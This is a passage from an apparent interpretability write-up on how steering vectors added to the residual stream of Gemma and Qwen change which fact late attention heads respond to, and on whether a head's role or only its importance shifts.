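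A second experiment gives much clearer evidence that the role of a head can change. Mohapatra and Bassett asked Gemma and Qwen whether the connection in fact 1 was present. Before layer 12, they added to the residual stream a vector representing the difference between asking about fact 2 and asking about fact 1. The written question was still about fact 1, but both models answered the question about fact 2. This happened on all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers, counting edits in both directions. Random changes of the same size never altered an answer.

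Before the edit, switching fact 1 between present and absent moved the output of one late head in Gemma by a mean squared distance of 16.4, while switching fact 2 moved it by only 0.2. After the edit, the figures were 0.1 for fact 1 and 16.7 for fact 2, so the head responded about as strongly as before, but to the other fact. Most heads in the later layers of both models shifted in the same way. This is the best evidence for shared components, because the models did not switch to a separate set of heads for the other fact.

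The effect of one head on another also changed, but by very different amounts in the two models. The researchers shifted an earlier head's output and recorded how a later head responded, with and without the edit. They then used these records to predict the later head's response when a fact changed. Predicting from the record for the matching condition, instead of the average of the two, reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

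A head's importance can stay constant while its role changes. For example, removing a head might lower the answer margin by 1 whether the question is about fact 1 or fact 2, even though the head carries different information for each. Conversely, the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium changed in importance between tasks but kept the same role.

Whether the Gemma head's role changed depends on how we describe it. The role changed if it was to pass on fact 1, but stayed the same if it was to pass on whichever fact the question is about. Under the second description, the head is a general tool rather than part of a module for one task, and it should also respond to fact 3 when the question is about that fact. Mohapatra and Bassett switched only between facts 1 and 2 in this experiment, so they did not test that prediction.
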